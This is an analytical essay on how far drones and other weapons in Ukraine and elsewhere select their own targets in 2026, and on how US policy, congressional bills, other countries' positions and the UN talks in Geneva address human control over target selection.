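Euromaidan Press reports that fibre-optic FPV drones have reached the battlefield around Kharkiv, and that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya. Another version of the Molniya flies without a pilot. Both are responses to jamming, but the fibre-optic version connects the pilot to the drone by cable, so an army can counter jamming and still have a person choose the target.

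Fibre-optic control has drawbacks. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, the cable can snag or break, and the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. Fibre also does little to protect pilots from attack, since they have to stay at the other end of the cable unless a second connection carries the signal farther back. Armies that worry more about losing pilots therefore have more reason to choose drones that need no pilot over fibre.

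The CSIS study of Ukraine found that AI was taking over particular functions, but that drones typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. People still decided whether to attack. The word "unmanned" can be misleading. In an example from the study, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry, and people operated all the robots remotely.

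CSIS also notes that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for any unmanned system. Claims like the one a Ukrainian officer made in 2022, that his side already ran "fully robotic operations", may therefore mean only that the systems were unmanned.

The study concerns Ukraine and was done before the V2U and the new Molniya became prominent, so it can't show how Russia used its drones in 2026. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russia as moving toward autonomous decisions in small steps, particularly at the front.

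Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment, which took no part in the ten-drone test, told New Scientist that his soldiers use drones that lock onto targets, follow them and fly the last metres on their own. He said an operator is always involved because Ukraine follows international humanitarian law and takes great care to avoid civilian casualties. But an officer speaking to the foreign press would probably say this whether or not it was true, and Polozhukhno can vouch only for his own regiment.

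There are also practical reasons to keep people in control. CSIS found that sensors malfunctioned in harsh weather and that software had trouble following fast-moving or camouflaged targets. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter cited by Glavcom, thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war. If he is right, keeping pilots is in commanders' own interest, but only as long as pilots do better than the software.

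### Drones that attack other drones

Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones, some self-guided, to ram or blow up Russian drones. They are more like missile defences than drones that hunt soldiers, because they attack only uncrewed aircraft. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones (long-range attack drones of Iranian design) in October 2025, according to CSIS, or about 170 a day.

People often still choose the target. Fedorov said on 8 June 2026 that Ukrainian drones were already intercepting Shaheds autonomously. By his account, an operator watches the targets moving in real time, selects one and gives the command, and the interceptor then flies to that Shahed, recognises it and homes in. This is terminal guidance with a longer approach, and "autonomously" describes the flight after a person has selected the target.

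The Cipher Brief says the Octopus, another Ukrainian interceptor, is meant to detect and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Supervisors would set the rules and watch, so it would have a human on the loop, like a ship's Phalanx gun. The article argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents, which is persuasive when a delay could let a Shahed hit a block of flats. But a description of the design does not establish how crews use the Octopus.

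Ukrainian rules seem to require more human involvement than the design does. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that "for now" needs a person only at the last stage, according to the Bulgarian report *Украински AI*. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* says the rules require that person to confirm the attack, and that Kokhanovskyy would very much like to remove this step.

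As interceptors multiply, machines could appear to be taking over target selection across the war when they are mostly choosing among incoming drones. However, the same developers also work on weapons that attack people, and experience with one kind may help them build the other. Work on interceptors is less helpful for the hard part, telling a soldier from a medic or a farmer, because almost anything shaped like a Shahed is a fair target for an interceptor.

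### How far one war supports a general claim

Ukraine shows how an army under heavy jamming can move from piloted to self-targeting drones in small steps, using parts anyone can buy. Other militaries that expect jamming will probably face the same pressure, and it is already affecting American plans. CSIS's 2026 paper argues that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises because Russia is learning from every engagement.

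The equipment is also spreading. The US Army frequently uses the Hornet in training. General Cherry, the Ukrainian company whose interceptors brought down the AI-equipped Molniya, has reached the final stage of a Pentagon programme for cheap drones. Neither fact shows that American forces will let these weapons select targets. The company's interceptors destroy other drones, and buyers can use the hardware and still require a person to approve targets.

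Several features of this war make self-targeting drones more attractive than they would be elsewhere. Both sides use enormous numbers of expendable aircraft, some costing as little as $400. Ukraine is very short of soldiers. Many civilians have left the area near the front line, so an army may persuade itself that anything moving in a given strip of land is hostile. But the same kind of weapon killed a student in Zaporizhzhia, where civilians still live.

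Evidence about self-targeting drones is also likely to remain thin. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator's log or video for investigators to check. Captured computers can provide some of the missing evidence, as the unencrypted modules did in Zaporizhzhia, but only until their makers start encrypting them. Euromaidan Press reports that the intercepted AI Molniya carried a separate circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the cover.

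Larger weapons give militaries different incentives. A navy with a few hundred anti-ship missiles has too few to waste on whatever matches a stored picture, and hitting a neutral ship could bring another country into the war. It can also pay for better radios, satellite relays and aircraft to keep the missile in contact. The United States decided not to field LOCAAS, a small missile that would have searched for vehicles by itself, but its military was not short of people and did not face this kind of jamming. Ukraine is good evidence of what can happen when a military has both problems.

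## Whether military rules still require a person to choose

The main American policy on autonomous weapons has never required a person to choose every target. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, lets the armed forces build weapons that select their own targets under certain conditions. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision, and in November diplomats in Geneva argued over whether to negotiate a treaty. Even before a new weapon reaches combat, rules like these can indicate what militaries expect to do.

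### What the American directive asks for

Horowitz, whose office oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the requirement for appropriate human judgement means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person need not decide which object the weapon hits. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone to a particular valley at a particular hour, for a sound military reason, could meet the standard without knowing which radars are there. The word "appropriate" adds flexibility because,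 according to an American government paper of 2018, no fixed level of judgement suits every situation.

The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls the operators can readily understand. If a weapon's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. These conditions should reduce mistakes, but a weapon that picks its own targets can satisfy all of them.

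Some weapons also need approval from senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need".

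According to the Department of Defense, autonomous weapons need the review unless they meet specific exemptions. Supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against incoming attacks are exempt, and weapons with only semi-autonomous modes don't need it either.

The 2023 revision changed little of this. Officials called it a clarification, and its main addition was a working group to support the senior review. When the directive first appeared, the Federation of American Scientists quoted its definition of an autonomous weapon, which referred to "a human operator". The 2023 definition uses "an operator", which makes no difference as long as an operator is a person.

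### Why no weapon had needed the review by 2019

According to a 2019 American statement, no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The simplest explanation is that nobody had proposed a weapon that required it. Defense leaders had already rejected LOCAAS, the small missile that searched for vehicles, and later developers may have expected their proposals to be rejected too.

Developers may also have kept their weapons in the semi-autonomous category, where the Pentagon put the anti-ship missile LRASM. Programme managers have a good reason to do this, because it avoids two rounds of approval by some of the department's most senior officials. The directive keeps a person in charge of the choice if it leads a manager to change the design so that an operator must pick the target. But a manager could instead describe the target as a "specific target group" without changing the weapon.

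The exemptions also explain part of the result, because missile defences such as Phalanx and Patriot do not need the review. Secret programmes may be another reason, since a public statement might leave them out.

The classification of LRASM and the exemptions are both on record, so these explanations have more support than the idea that nobody wanted such weapons. The 2019 statement is weak evidence that people were selecting the targets of American weapons. But it suggests that a permissive rule can go unused for years, at least for the kinds of weapon that would have triggered the review.

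As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, but also no direct denial from the Pentagon.

The Pentagon must now send Congress's defence committees an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. It must also notify Congress if anyone waives the review. People who are allowed to read these reports could learn from them whether a weapon has gone through the process since 2019.

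### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. Whether the Pentagon issued the update is unconfirmed. The law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice does not go to the public.

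The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to let weapons choose targets, but an armed drone that picks its own targets while a person watches would meet that definition. An update could therefore follow the memorandum closely without requiring a person to choose targets.

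There is no confirmed new text to compare with the 2023 version, but some changes would matter much more than others:

| Part of the directive | The 2023 text | A change that would give weapons more of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups that an operator selected | Counting a whole class of targets, such as every tank in a district, as a "specific group" |
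| Supervision | A weapon that can't finish within the intended time and area must stop or ask the operator | Letting the weapon continue its search without asking |
| Review | Senior officials approve a weapon before development and again before use | More exemptions, fewer approvals or easier waivers |

A broader meaning of "specific group" would be the easiest of these to overlook. Weapons that search a wide area could then keep the label "semi-autonomous" and avoid the senior review, and officials could truthfully say they had approved no new autonomous weapons.

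A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or restricted operators' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his view that the 2023 rules keep weapons within geographical limits and allow people to terminate an attack. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

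Horowitz was less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the 2023 text could adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He is probably right that commanders don't want weapons that fail. But a reliable weapon can still select its own targets, so his argument addresses Gallego's concern about accidents better than the concern about who chooses targets.

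### What officials say about people in the loop

The revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 covers developments further in the future than the directive does. NDTV reports that a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

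Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The department did not say which decisions count as critical, which weakens the assurance. Launching a weapon into an area is plainly a critical decision, but a person could make it without choosing what the weapon hits.

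Another official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong in the narrow sense of "in the loop", since missile defences can run with a human only supervising, or "on the loop". The official may have meant only that a person always starts the process and remains responsible for it.

### Congress moves the other way

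While the White House was asking for faster adoption, a Senate committee voted to put some of the Pentagon's safeguards into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's annual defence bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and include a way to intervene or end an attack. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses.

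The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, but it would not require a person to choose conventional targets. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Its rules on intervention would favour keeping a human on the loop, which is stricter than the present directive in the case of weapons that nobody can recall after launch.

The Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, so support for human judgement is not confined to one party. But the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that work on a final bill continued in November, and that bill may leave out the Senate's language.

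### Britain, Russia, China and Ukraine

In 2026, Britain also debated dropping the requirement that people always choose targets, though its published policy was already looser than that wording suggests. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. Setting limits in advance can leave the weapon to choose which object to attack.

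Those who want to keep a firm rule can object that limits of this kind leave it largely uncertain what will be inside the area when the weapon arrives. Those who favour flexibility can answer that the firm rule, applied literally, would forbid ships from using their missile defences in automatic mode. Neither argument is evidence that British forces have used a weapon that selects targets on land.

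Russia's formal position leaves the most room for weapons to select targets without a person. Russia has told the UN talks that existing law is sufficient, and it defines lethal autonomous weapons as fully autonomous unmanned equipment "other than ordnance". A drone that dives into its target could count as ordnance, and the definition would then exclude the weapons that Russia is reportedly testing in Ukraine.

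China says it supports banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but describes them extremely narrowly. To qualify, a weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention at any stage, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and be able to evolve by learning on its own. A loitering munition with an off switch would not meet this description, even if it normally picked every target itself. China could therefore support its own proposed ban and still field most of the weapons that worry campaigners.

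Ukraine's developers want fewer restrictions, while its diplomats are open to new ones. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a new international protocol. Ukraine's own rules reportedly still require a person to confirm attacks, but the reported test of ten drones near Bakhmut, if it happened, seems to have gone ahead without this confirmation.

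### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules. They did not agree on whether the rules should be binding, according to A News.

That question went to the treaty's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

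Russia also delayed the talks by objecting to the rules of procedure. Diplomats said these objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026), and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words. They finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

The resulting compromise gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty remained open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument.

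The 163 votes overstate support for a strict treaty, because a country can vote to negotiate an instrument and then argue that it should be voluntary. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider talks outside the convention, where no single country could veto a text. Those talks would probably produce a stronger agreement, but the countries that make many of the weapons would probably not join it.

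Even the rules that the ICRC wants would not require a person to choose every target. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the others. A ship could still let its guns select incoming missiles. Almost nobody is proposing that machines select no targets, so the dispute in Geneva is about which targets they may select and under what limits.

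### Preparing for a shift or keeping an option

The events of 2026 could mean that militaries are already handing over target selection and adjusting their rules to match. In January, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Liang. The new doctrine and Trump's memorandum followed within months. The dispute supports this interpretation, because a government has little reason to fight a supplier over a restriction it never expects to matter.

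In September, Hegseth also announced a command for autonomous warfare to bring together the armed forces' drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to start operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons. If one operator has to handle many drones at once, pressure to let the drones choose targets will grow.

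The other reading is that the United States has not decided to use such weapons but wants to be free to do so later. American officials have long said that they might have to develop them if rivals did, and the doctrine says only that future warfare "may require" them. The memorandum also gives a different reason for the stance toward suppliers, namely that no company should be able to disable or block a system that troops depend on. A government could insist on this even if people still chose every target.

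The new command also fits this reading, because a person can pilot an unmanned drone remotely. Opposition to a treaty fits it too, since countries often resist limits on weapons they don't have, in case an opponent gets them first.

For the United States, the public evidence favors the second reading. Since 2012 the directive has permitted weapons that select targets, and nobody has shown that American forces use them to attack people or vehicles on land. But keeping the option open still matters, because permission to skip the approval step can be granted much faster than a new weapon can be developed.

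Russia's diplomats, by contrast, resist new rules while its forces reportedly use drones that select their own targets, so its position looks more like an attempt to protect a practice it has already begun. The evidence for this use comes from captured drones and Ukrainian officials. Russia's stance in Geneva suggests only that it has a motive to use such drones.

An American shift would show more clearly in a waiver of the senior review, an approval in one of the annual reports to Congress, or a new definition of "specific target group" that covers whole classes of target. Orders telling crews when they may switch off the approval step would be even more direct evidence, but militaries rarely publish them.

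### How far practice can differ from the rules

Troops can operate under tighter limits than the rules require. Operators reportedly approve each attack by the Altius drone, although the directive would allow a supervised version that needed no approval. Commanders may choose tighter limits because they distrust the software or fear hitting their own side.

Troops and developers can also fail to follow a rule. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its six principles for responsible AI. The principles are separate from Directive 3000.09 and carry less force because they are set out in a memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which automatically identify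 targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is too small a sample to show how common this is, and some were at an early stage. But the review also found a shortage of people to do the checking. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the office responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding by two-thirds for a separate office that tests weapons in realistic conditions. The directive's testing requirements could therefore be applied less thoroughly even if their wording does not change.

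A rule also does not record what a crew had selected in a particular attack. The Senate's proposal to keep target selection data would help investigators find out, as long as the weapon sends the data back before it explodes.
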